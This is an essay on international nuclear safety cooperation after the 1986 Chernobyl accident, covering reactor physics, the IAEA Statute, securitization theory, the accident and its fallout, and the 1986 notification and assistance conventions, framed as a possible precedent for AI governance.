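# International nuclear safety cooperation after Chernobyl as a precedent for AI

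## What does it mean to treat reactor safety apart from nuclear weapons?

Governments and power companies cooperate internationally on nuclear safety through treaties, common standards and reviews of each other's plants, to prevent reactor accidents and limit the harm when one happens. Much of this cooperation dates from the years after 26 April 1986, when a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded and the wind carried its fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union and the United States both took part, although each kept more than ten thousand nuclear warheads and negotiated about them in separate, far more secretive talks.

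People who think about artificial intelligence (AI), another technology in which the leading states are rivals, have since looked to this history. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to the nuclear past for lessons about AI, and notes that many critics think the two fields are too different for the comparison to help. How useful this history is for AI depends on what exactly governments separated when they set reactor safety apart from weapons, which is partly a question of physics.

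### How a reactor accident differs from a bomb

Reactors and bombs use the same reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, releasing energy, two or three more neutrons, and two lighter nuclei called fission products. Many of these are radioactive. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its activity in eight days, while caesium-137 stays in soil and food and takes thirty years to lose half its activity.

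A nuclear bomb is designed to make the chain reaction grow as fast as possible. It brings nearly pure fissile material together very quickly and releases its energy within about a millionth of a second, before the metal flies apart. The fuel in most power reactors contains only a few per cent of uranium-235, and it sustains a reaction only because water or graphite slows the neutrons. Operators can keep the reaction steady because a small share of the neutrons, less than one in a hundred, emerges seconds late, which gives the control rods time to move. If the reaction does run away, heat breaks up the fuel and stops the reaction early. Steam or hydrogen may still blow up the building, but with far less force than a nuclear weapon.

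A reactor is dangerous because of the fission products that build up inside it. A reactor of Chernobyl's size, which produces 3,200 megawatts of heat, splits a little over three kilograms of fuel a day, while the Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram in total. After a year of steady operation, such a reactor has produced roughly a tonne of fission products, some of which are intensely radioactive.

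The radioactive decay of these products also keeps the fuel hot after operators stop the chain reaction. It produces six or seven per cent of full power at first and about half a per cent a day later, so pumps have to keep cooling the core. If the pumps fail, the water boils off, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and split, and radioactive gases, iodine and caesium begin to escape before the fuel melts. Whether they get outside then depends on the steel vessel and the containment building. At Chernobyl, a surge of power burst the core open, the reactor had no full containment, and the damaged core released radioactive material into the air for about ten days.

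Wind can carry radioactive material from a reactor accident across borders. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Energy and the Environment* uses Chernobyl as an example of a risk that falls on every state, including those that have chosen not to build reactors. Unlike a missile strike, a reactor accident has no chosen target, and the country's own citizens usually get the heaviest dose. The civil and military industries are still connected, however, because every uranium-fuelled reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs.

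### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear specialists distinguish between safety, security, and safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. For example, a plant keeps diesel generators so that the cooling pumps can run when the grid fails. Security means protection against hostile people, such as the armed guards at a plant's gate. Şebnem Udum, a scholar of international relations, defines it as preventing theft of nuclear material, sabotage, or unauthorized access to facilities and transport. Safeguards are checks on whether a government is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies and leave sealed cameras beside the storage pool to find out.

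The difference affects what people can safely tell one another. An engineer who learns why a valve stuck can usually explain it to colleagues abroad with little risk, but a guard commander who published his patrol times would help intruders avoid the patrols. A safeguards inspector's findings are credible only if the inspected government cannot edit them.

Reactor safety overlaps somewhat with protection against attack. A thick containment dome keeps radioactivity in and an attacker's explosives out, and a detailed account of how a cooling system fails could help a saboteur as well as an engineer. Public concern about the two has nevertheless come from different events. Drafters working on a resolution for PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, attributed concern about safety to Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident, and a more recent wave of attention to terrorist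 attacks in France and Belgium. They also remarked on the secrecy around the operation of civil nuclear plants.

### What governments agreed in 1956

The IAEA Statute, which opened for signature on 26 October 1956, lists safeguards and safety as separate functions of the Agency in Article III. Under paragraph A.5, the Agency administers safeguards so that the materials and help it supplies do not further any military purpose. Under paragraph A.6, it sets standards of safety "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". Paragraph A.6 does not mention military use. The IAEA's later printed edition lists three amendments to the Statute, which took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and all of them concern Article VI, on the Board of Governors. So the member states left the wording of both functions unchanged, even after Chernobyl.

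Under both paragraphs, the Agency's rules apply to projects that it supplies or supervises, and to the rest of a country's nuclear activity only if that country asks. A state that ran its own programme with its own uranium therefore had no obligations to the Agency under either one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material, but no worldwide treaty has made the Agency's safety standards compulsory in that way.

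The drafters of the 1956 Statute hardly separated safety from safeguards in the Agency's own projects. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need, and the same inspectors check for military diversion and for breaches of health and safety measures. The Agency may examine a reactor's design on both counts. If the Board of Governors finds either kind of breach, it must report it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council, and it can cut off assistance or call for the return of equipment. The usual account, in which safety was always a mild technical matter for engineers and safeguards a tough one for diplomats, is too simple for the 1956 text.

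Those powers applied only to governments that wanted something from the Agency, and the states with the most advanced reactor technology were its suppliers. These states also had a say in whether the Agency would exist, because its Statute could enter into force only after eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

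Two clauses in the Statute suggest why these states kept safety in their own hands. The Agency must act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States", and each member "should" share whatever information it judges helpful. A foreign safety inspector with real authority would have had to see the inside of a reactor. Its owners might regard what he saw as commercial property, and the military might regard it as secret if the civil design descended from plants that made plutonium for bombs. The inspector could also have shut down a power station on which a city relied. A far more intrusive proposal had already failed. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to one international body. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt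 to cement American dominance.

The motives behind the more modest Agency were also mixed. President Eisenhower proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Röhrlich reads the proposal as an effort to share civil technology and curb the spread of weapons, but also to draw public attention away from the military uses of nuclear technology and towards the peaceful ones. An organisation charged with spreading reactors had little reason to impose compulsory rules that might deter countries from buying them. Röhrlich also disputes the common idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She points out that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line ran, and that states settled it by negotiation. Her argument concerns weapons and civil fuel more than accidents, but it is a good reason not to assume that physics alone separates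 reactor safety from weapons.

### Securitization and its reverse

Governments can also separate two issues by how they talk about them. Ole Wæver, a member of the Copenhagen School of international relations, argued in his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* that security is best understood as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like making a promise. An official declares that some development threatens the survival of the state. Because survival comes before every other question, the official claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and ordinary rules about debate, disclosure or legality give way. Wæver called this securitization. He accepted that the threat may be real, but argued that treating it this way is a choice, and one that elites can abuse.

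Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed the idea into a general method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They looked for securitization in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. They also placed public issues on a scale, from those the state does not deal with, through those handled by normal policy, with budgets and arguments, to those that are securitized. Desecuritization moves an issue back from the securitized end, "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process" of politics, a definition from the book quoted in Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012). An audience has to accept the original claim of emergency, so in principle it can also withdraw its consent, though Hansen observes that this gets harder once secrecy has become routine and nobody needs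 to justify it aloud.

Hungarian minorities in neighboring countries are an example. In the 1990s the European Union encouraged prospective members to settle cross-border minority questions without force or the language of threat, and the subject became much less contentious. Early in 2011 Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians living abroad, Slovakia saw this as a nationalist move, and tension returned. One reading Hansen offers is that the dispute had never ended and had stayed in the background only as long as both sides kept accommodating each other.

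Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", and one of his arguments for it bears on reactors. He doubted that pollution belonged on the security agenda, partly because environmental damage is generally unintentional, while security thinking has traditionally concerned contests between wills. He also feared that calling pollution a security issue would bring centralised state responses and a habit of blaming outsiders. A drifting radioactive cloud is nearly as good an example of unintentional damage as acid rain. But a government chooses whether to warn its neighbours about the cloud, and officials who keep quiet may well cite state security.

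### The claim, and whose claim it is

The claim to test is that reactor safety became a technical matter on which enemies could cooperate while their weapons rivalry continued. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the claim is that someone desecuritized reactor safety.

Diplomats in 1986 could not have described it in these terms, because Wæver's chapter appeared nine years later, and Hansen notes that both terms are still missing from his writings of the late 1980s. The founders of the theory did not build it on reactors either. Wæver's four cases were East-West relations between 1960 and 1990, the environment, the identity of societies, and European security after the Cold War. The applications with which Hansen opens her survey range from minority rights in Eastern Europe to female soldiers in Sierra Leone. The closest to Chernobyl in time and place is a study of Mikhail Gorbachev's Murmansk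 Initiative, which concerned relations between states in the Arctic. The geographer Simon Dalby does include Chernobyl in the rethinking of security at the end of the Cold War, but he treats it as one of the events that showed how much besides enemy armies could endanger people. That is an argument for counting more problems as security problems, not fewer.

The substance of the claim comes instead from research on nuclear cooperation. The closest study in Hatz's review, by Jeffrey Ding (2024), compares cases in which the United States did or did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding explains the outcomes by the complexity of the technology and the degree of trust, and desecuritization plays no part in the study as Hatz describes it. The label "desecuritization" is therefore retrospective, and applies a theory developed for détente to a history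 that others wrote in other terms. That does not make the label wrong, but its use needs to be justified.

Hansen distinguishes four forms of desecuritization, and the one she calls change through stabilisation looks the most promising. In this form, people stop treating an issue in terms of security while the larger conflict still looms, and each side accepts the other as legitimate. She took it from détente, so it suits the Cold War. But an issue that has left the emergency agenda in this way can return to it.

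The word "technical" is more troublesome, because Hansen would reserve "desecuritization" for a move into open political argument. An issue that passes from generals to engineers without public debate has, in her terms, been depoliticised, and contestable decisions become fixed in institutions just as they do under secrecy. Some post-Chernobyl arrangements look like this. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which power companies founded in 1989, passes reports of mishaps among its members, often through secure channels closed to outsiders, according to an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Rivals could talk there partly because their discussions were closed to the public.

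It is also unclear how securitized reactor safety was to begin with. In the United States, hearings, lawsuits and protests over nuclear plants were ordinary politics well before 1986. The Soviet case was different. Wæver argues that Western governments, secure at home, kept the idea of security mostly for military threats, while governments in the East feared their own societies and applied it to almost any contact with the West. Moscow's delay in releasing information about Chernobyl is what one would expect from such a government. *Learning from Chornobyl?* (EUIdeas, 2026) contrasts that delay with Japan's declaration of an emergency on the day of the Fukushima accident. If anyone desecuritized reactor accidents after 1986, it was mainly the Soviet side.

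The timing also limits the evidence. Governments concluded the first two treaties in September 1986, during the Cold War, and WANO held its founding meeting in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened. But when states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, the Soviet Union had been gone for more than two years, and the parties were no longer enemies in the sense the claim requires.

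## How did Chernobyl's fallout lead to two treaties within five months?

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station were testing whether a turbine running down could still power the plant's cooling pumps. The test ended in explosions that destroyed the reactor. On the afternoon of 27 April, buses evacuated about 49,000 people from Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The Soviet government had still not announced the accident abroad, although the wind was carrying the first part of the radioactive release north-west over Belarus and the Baltic Sea.

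On the morning of 28 April, an employee with radioactive particles on his shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The managers suspected their own reactors and evacuated staff, but other Swedish stations then reported similar readings. Sweden's defence research institute, which had sampled the air for decades to detect foreign weapons tests, found caesium-134 in its filters. This isotope builds up over months in reactor fuel and hardly forms at all in a bomb, so the institute's scientists could tell that the source was a reactor. Weather data indicated that the particles had come from the south-east. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow about an accident and received denials, but at nine that evening Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

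Concealment failed because other governments had radiation detectors outside Moscow's control, some of them intended for monitoring Soviet nuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet commission on the accident, later maintained that officials had not understood its scale or realised that contamination would cross their borders. It is hard to accept that they did not understand the scale, since the authorities had evacuated a town the day before the Swedish alarm. It is more plausible that they did not expect contamination to reach other countries, because emergency planners at the time focused on the area within tens of kilometres of a plant, and the nearest foreign border was more than 400 kilometres away.

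### Where the fallout landed

Over the next ten days the wind changed direction several times, so different countries received different parts of the release. In a report that August, Soviet scientists estimated the total at 50 million curies, plus or minus 50 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. About a quarter escaped on the first day, and nearly half between 2 and 5 May, when heat was still driving iodine out of the smouldering core. The scientists estimated that 18 per cent of the reactor's iodine and 12 per cent of its caesium had escaped. Later estimates put the figures at about half of the iodine and a third of the caesium, partly because the first calculation had counted only material that fell inside the Soviet Union.

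Scientists usually map the fallout by its caesium-137, and treat land as contaminated above 37,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per square metre. About 190,000 square kilometres of Europe exceeded that level, three quarters of it in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Belarus had about 46,500 square kilometres, more than a fifth of its territory. Sweden had about 12,000, Finland 11,500 and Austria 8,600. Austria had no working nuclear power station, because its voters had refused in 1978 to let its only one open. Spain, which had several, received almost nothing. Within each country, contamination was worst where rain had fallen while the cloud was overhead, as it had on the Swedish coast around Gävle and in the hills of north Wales.

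The doses were even more uneven. The United Nations committee that assesses radiation exposure later estimated that, over the first twenty years, the 530,000 recovery workers received an average of about 120 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) each, the 115,000 people evacuated in 1986 about 30, and people who stayed in the contaminated parts of the three Soviet republics about 9. Other Europeans received an average of 0.3, roughly what natural radiation delivers in six or seven weeks. By 2005, more than 6,000 people who had been children or adolescents in the affected Soviet regions had developed thyroid cancer, and fifteen of them had died. Many of the cancers were caused by drinking milk that contained iodine-131.

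Food restrictions spread much further than any measurable harm to health. Moscow had not warned Poland either, although it was a Soviet ally, and from 29 April the Polish health service gave iodine to more than ten million children to keep radioactive iodine out of their thyroid glands. In May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from Eastern Europe. In June the British government restricted the sale of sheep in parts of Wales, Cumbria and Scotland, more than 2,000 kilometres from the reactor. The restrictions covered nearly 10,000 farms, and the last ones were lifted in 2012. Swedish inspectors condemned most of the reindeer meat from the first slaughter season, because reindeer eat lichen, which absorbs caesium from rain and air.

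Governments disagreed about how much contamination was dangerous. Federal advisers in West Germany accepted up to 500 becquerels of iodine-131 in a litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. Such differences helped the Soviet government when West European governments complained of losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food. The Soviet government refused to consider compensation, arguing that the restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for deciding who was liable.

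Within Europe, states were vulnerable to one another's reactors. A government could not protect its people by closing its own plants, as Austria had found, or by guarding its frontier. The communist states were also at risk, because winds in Europe blow more often from the west than from the east, so a release from a French or West German reactor would be more likely to reach the Soviet bloc than the reverse. The vulnerability was regional and depended on the weather. Franz-Nikolaus Flakus and Larry Johnson of the IAEA wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1998) that Chernobyl had made clear that "a nuclear accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", which has some truth politically but is wrong about radiation doses. The two superpowers were hardly exposed to each other's reactors. American stations could measure the fallout that crossed the Atlantic, but the amounts were tiny. The United States'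 stake lay in its allies, its soldiers stationed in Europe, and the reputation of its own nuclear industry.

### The calls for a treaty in May

The leaders of the G7, the seven largest Western economies, were meeting in Tokyo while the cloud was still spreading. In a statement on 5 May, they said every country was responsible for providing prompt and complete information about accidents whose effects might cross borders, and that the Soviet Union had not done so. They called for an international convention as soon as possible. They also defended nuclear power as an energy source that more countries would use.

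In the same week, Hans Blix, the former Swedish foreign minister who headed the IAEA, visited the Soviet Union at its government's invitation. On 8 May he flew past the wrecked reactor in a helicopter. Soviet officials agreed to send the IAEA daily radiation readings from seven stations, most of them near the western border. They also promised to explain the accident to foreign experts in Vienna.

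Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke about the accident in public on 14 May, eighteen days after it. He spent much of his television address accusing Western politicians and journalists of using the accident for a campaign of lies. But he also proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, with a system of prompt warning, arrangements for mutual help, and a special conference in Vienna. In the same address he extended the Soviet halt to nuclear weapons tests until August and offered to meet President Reagan to agree on a test ban.

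Gorbachev linked reactor safety to nuclear weapons, presenting Chernobyl as a small taste of what nuclear war would bring. Other governments treated the two issues separately. They took up his proposals on accidents, which resembled what the G7 had just demanded, but the United States went on testing weapons. On 21 May, a week after the speech, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one on notification of accidents and one on assistance.

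### The guidelines that already existed

The experts could work fast because IAEA members had been working on the subject for about twenty years, though without much success. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), published by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western industrial states, recounts this history. Four Nordic countries and the IAEA signed an agreement on mutual help in radiation accidents in 1963. In the mid-1960s the IAEA worked on a draft agreement for all its members, but by 1967 its Board had concluded that they could not agree on it.

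Interest returned after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted but very little radioactivity escaped. In a 1982 questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries said they might not be able to cope with a major radiation accident alone. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention. Other members saw the value of a convention but thought negotiating it would take too long, and wanted advisory rules first. The Board settled for a study by experts. Soviet and American specialists both took part in the resulting meeting in the summer of 1982, which recommended the two sets of guidelines that became the models for the treaties.

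Experts finished the first set in 1983, and the IAEA published it as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). They tried to settle legal questions in advance so that lawyers would not have to argue about them during an accident. Under the guidelines, the country requesting help stays in overall control, but the foreign team keeps its own leader. The requesting country pays reasonable costs, lets equipment in free of duty, and takes over any legal claims against the helpers. The helpers should not talk to the press without consulting their hosts. In a technical annex, the experts listed what a team might bring, from mechanical robots to photographers, and warned that help from abroad would probably be limited in the first day or two. Governments could copy the text into a regional agreement or adopt it immediately in an emergency.

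The second set, on warnings, came from a group that met in May 1984, again with Soviet and American members. The IAEA published it as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The group recommended that states report any actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The 1986 convention kept that phrase and most of the list of facts that a warning should contain, such as the time and nature of the accident, the character of the release and the weather.

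The guidelines were voluntary, so the Soviet Union did not break a promise under them in April 1986. They were meant for neighbouring states that wished to make arrangements with each other, and they advised a government to warn a neighbour when the emergency zone around a plant crossed the border. The accident would have met the guidelines' general definition but not this practical rule, because no such zone around Chernobyl would have reached Poland, let alone Sweden. Drafters in 1986 had to turn advice for border regions into a duty that applied across a continent.

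Experts from 62 member states and ten international organisations negotiated the two treaties in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They began from working drafts, which the IAEA later reprinted in its record of the negotiation, along with both sets of guidelines and delegations' proposals on scope.

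The narrow scope of the task also helped. The drafters did not have to agree on how to build or run a reactor, and they largely avoided the hardest question, nuclear weapons. The same governments already had most of the text in 1985, as guidelines, but had not made it binding. The fallout made them want a treaty in 1986, and they could have one by September because the guidelines already existed.

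### What Soviet experts told Vienna, and what they left out

On 25 August, ten days after the drafters finished, about 500 specialists met in Vienna for the review that Soviet officials had promised Blix. According to *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*, an attendee's report, Blix told them that the notification and assistance schemes would go forward for adoption in September and that nobody would ask the meeting to endorse a resolution. The meeting had no part in writing the treaties, though it probably made them easier to sign.

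The Soviet delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, brought a 382-page report that put most of the blame on the operators, who had continued their test although the reactor was behaving erratically. *Tuesday 26 August, Working Groups*, another part of the attendee's report, records that the Soviet speakers were also frank about one serious weakness of the design. In the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, graphite slows the neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbs them. When the water boils, steam bubbles take its place, fewer neutrons are lost, the power rises and still more water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In most other reactors, water slows the neutrons, so a loss of water tends to stop the reaction.

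The speakers also announced changes to the remaining reactors of this type. Engineers would raise the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent to weaken the void effect, although this made the plants more expensive to run. They would also lengthen the control rods and add more of them.

The Soviet report impressed foreign experts. According to the IAEA's record, Belgium's delegate praised it at the Agency's special session in September. In a draft of the final document, the members thanked the Soviet experts for "valuable information for understanding the accident". The Agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior specialists, based its own account largely on the Soviet one.

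The Soviet experts had not explained a fault in the control rods. The rods contain a neutron absorber, and the standard way to stop a reactor in an emergency, called a scram, is to drop all of them into the core. Each RBMK rod also had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down again, a trip that took 18 seconds, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Because water absorbs neutrons and graphite hardly does, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, as they were that night, pressing the emergency button could increase the power.

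Soviet engineers had discovered this at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised a correction, but never made one. Western analysts worked out the effect for themselves in late 1986, when they struggled to reproduce the published power surge from steam bubbles alone. Soviet experts first acknowledged it at a conference in Vienna in 1987. INSAG then reviewed its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

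That review cleared the operators of several alleged violations. In 1986 INSAG had repeated the Soviet statement that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. No document had forbidden the use of all eight main pumps at once either. INSAG had also written that an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, which the operators had switched off, would have saved the reactor. In 1992 the group pointed out that normal procedure required the operators to switch it off at low power, and that the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor a little earlier. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff had no warning in the plant's documents that the emergency system could work in reverse.

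INSAG now gave most weight to the reactor's design and to Soviet institutions that had failed to pass on or act on what they knew. The staff at Chernobyl had never learned the causes of a 1975 accident at Leningrad involving the same type of reactor. INSAG still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test procedure on the spot. It also declined to say for certain that the rods had finally triggered the accident.

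The omission may have been deliberate. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report INSAG reprinted, found that documents sent to the government's own inquiry had identified some of the design defects by early June 1986, but that the papers for Vienna left them out. This implicates the officials who approved those papers more clearly than it does any one scientist who spoke there. One of the new rules that Soviet speakers announced in August required operators to keep every control rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This is the rule one would set to prevent the fault, but the audience heard it as one precaution among several.

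Foreign governments could check Soviet statements about the radioactive cloud with their own instruments, but they could not inspect the reactor's control rods from abroad. In August 1986 the Soviet state was unusually open, especially about what it had already failed to hide. Even so, Soviet scientists shared data on rod positions and power levels that within months let foreign analysts work out much of what had been left out.

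### Adoption and the disputes that remained

The IAEA's members met in special session in Vienna from 24 to 26 September. In a statement to the session, President Reagan said nuclear safety needed a collective international focus, which was close to what Gorbachev had proposed in May. According to the IAEA's record, the delegate from Hungary, a Soviet bloc country, regretted that it had taken a major accident to bring governments to agree.

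The sharpest dispute was over weapons. Many governments, including India's, wanted a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons as well. The five states that officially had them, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, refused but promised to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country. The two superpowers were on the same side of this dispute, against much of the membership.

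Delegations also argued about how serious an accident must be before a government has to report it. The Netherlands wanted members to report voluntarily any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant's fence, even if contamination was not about to cross a border. The conference referred such proposals to the Board of Governors for later discussion. The IAEA's record also shows rival texts for the closing document, with amendments from Denmark and Luxembourg and two draft resolutions that Mexico submitted for the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc. The question of compensation was no further along than it had been in the spring.

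On 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion, the 94 delegations adopted both conventions by consensus, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once. Many delegates spoke less about fallout than about public confidence in nuclear energy, which most of them considered essential to a modern economy. Governments that meant to keep nuclear power were partly using the agreements to defend the industry. Blix called the conventions the "common denominator that was achievable today".

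A journalist asked him what difference the new agreement would have made in April, given that the Soviet Union had helped to write the guidelines behind it. "There is a difference between guidelines and an obligation," he replied. The notification convention came into force on 27 October 1986, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

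## What do the two 1986 conventions oblige states to do?

The obligation that Blix contrasted with guidelines is short. The articles on what a government must do in an accident fill less than three pages of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an unofficial copy of the treaty. Three states had to accept the convention before it could take effect. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986), Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, signed on the day of adoption without waiting for ratification, and the convention came into force a month later.

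### When a government must give warning

Under Article 1, the duty arises when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The accident must also involve a facility or activity on a list that includes reactors, fuel and waste plants, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources in medicine, farming, industry and research, and the radioactive material that powers some satellites.

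The Early Notification Convention's list covers any reactor "wherever located", including those on ships, in submarines and in orbit. A Soviet satellite carrying a reactor had broken up over northern Canada in 1978. Article 1 does not limit the duty to notify to civil reactors, so it also applies to a naval reactor accident if the fallout could matter to another country.

The drafters did not define "radiological safety significance" or give figures for the size of a release, the dose to people or the contamination of land. Someone therefore has to judge whether a release matters to another country, and the government responsible for the plant does so first because at that stage only it knows about the accident. No article gives the IAEA power to declare that an accident has happened or to demand a report on one.

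Article 1 sets no numerical limit, for good reason. It requires a government to warn its neighbours as soon as a release is likely, whereas a government that had to wait for a reading above some limit would warn them only after the release. A number would also have been hard to agree in 1986, when even the authorities within West Germany used different limits for iodine in milk. But the wording is flawed because a government with a high limit may honestly think a release insignificant, although it will make milk unsaleable across the border, where the limit is lower.

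The wording also leaves room for the excuse that Shcherbina gave. If Soviet officials really believed that the contamination would stay inside their borders, they could have argued that they had no duty to tell anyone on 26 April. The argument would have been weak, since a burning core open to the sky plainly "may" send material abroad, but no outsider could have challenged it that day. The denials to Swedish diplomats on 28 April, however, would have been a clear breach of the convention.

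Some governments wanted a wider duty to report accidents. Italy declared that states should report every accident, including those with effects only at home, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), a circular that reprints the statements governments attached to the two treaties. Saudi Arabia took the same view. Both countries joined anyway, and the text did not change.

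### What the warning contains

Under Article 2, the government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and the states that are or may be physically affected, what has happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" supply information that helps those states limit the harm. The article sets no deadline in hours for either step. The government can contact those states directly or through the IAEA, so two governments that do not talk to each other can still exchange warnings.

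Article 5 lists the information in eight items:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the known or presumed cause and the likely course of events
- the quantity, composition, chemical form and height of the release
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of radiation monitoring
- protective measures outside the plant
- the expected behaviour of the release over time

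This is roughly what a forecaster needs to work out where a cloud will come down. The height matters because material that rises higher usually travels further. The sender only has to share what it knows at the time, but it must send updates as the emergency develops and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer an affected state's questions promptly. Recipients can use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

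The IAEA acts as a relay. It must pass the first alert at once to its members, the parties, any other state at risk and relevant international organisations, and it supplies detailed data to members and parties on request. The IAEA and each party must name a contact point that is available day and night. The IAEA's emergency centre in Vienna formally began operating in 1989. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the centre could send data through the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network, and by 1996 it had 245 national contact points to reach.

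Only the state responsible for the facility has a duty to warn others. A state that detects fallout from another country, as Sweden did, doesn't have to report it. When West Germany signed, it said that neighbouring states affected by an accident should also exchange information about its effects, and hoped that others would do so. Under Article 8, a party with no nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a state that has a nuclear programme but hasn't joined the convention, and so might never warn it of an accident.

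### Weapons and weapon tests

The list in Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" accidents that the main duty does not cover, so reporting a weapons accident is voluntary. This would apply to crashes like those of American bombers near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968. In both, the conventional explosives in the hydrogen bombs on board scattered plutonium over the ground or ice.

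The five nuclear-weapon states offered assurances instead. The American energy secretary, John Herrington, told the special session on 24 September 1986 that the United States would "voluntarily provide notification" of any other nuclear accident with significant effects across borders. Asked whether that included military accidents, he replied "Yes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US will inform if radiation leaks* (1986). Soviet and British representatives had already made similar promises.

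Only Britain put its promise on the treaty record. When it signed, and again when it ratified in 1990, it affirmed that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of such an accident to military facilities or equipment. The other four states' statements on the convention, as printed by the IAEA, cover matters such as courts and early application and do not mention weapons.

India objected most strongly. It called the convention defective for treating nuclear-weapon states differently, and argued that fallout does equal damage whatever its source. India still ratified it, citing "solemn assurances" from the five nuclear-weapon states that they would report all accidents, and said it considered such public declarations as valid as other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka also recorded that they interpreted the convention in light of these assurances.

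India's legal argument has some support. In 1974 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the French announcements were firmer than statements qualified by "voluntarily" or "in practice", and Herrington had promised to report only accidents with effects across borders. India could not have taken the argument to the ICJ under the convention, because it had refused to accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty.

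### Asking for help and giving it

The second treaty, the Assistance Convention, applies to any nuclear accident or radiological emergency, even if no radioactive material crosses a border. Its first parties were Norway, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus. The last two were Soviet republics with their own seats in international organisations.

A state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, even if the accident began in another state's territory. It must say what kind of help it wants or work this out with the helper. The state that receives the request must "promptly decide and notify" whether it can help and on what terms (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). It may decline, and no state has to ask for help. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within their capabilities, which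 experts and equipment they could make available.

Most of the remaining articles turn the advice of the 1984 guidelines into treaty law. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the host still directs the operation and takes over legal claims against the helpers. Both sides must protect confidential information they come across and use it only for the assistance. This rule probably made it easier to let a foreign team into a damaged plant.

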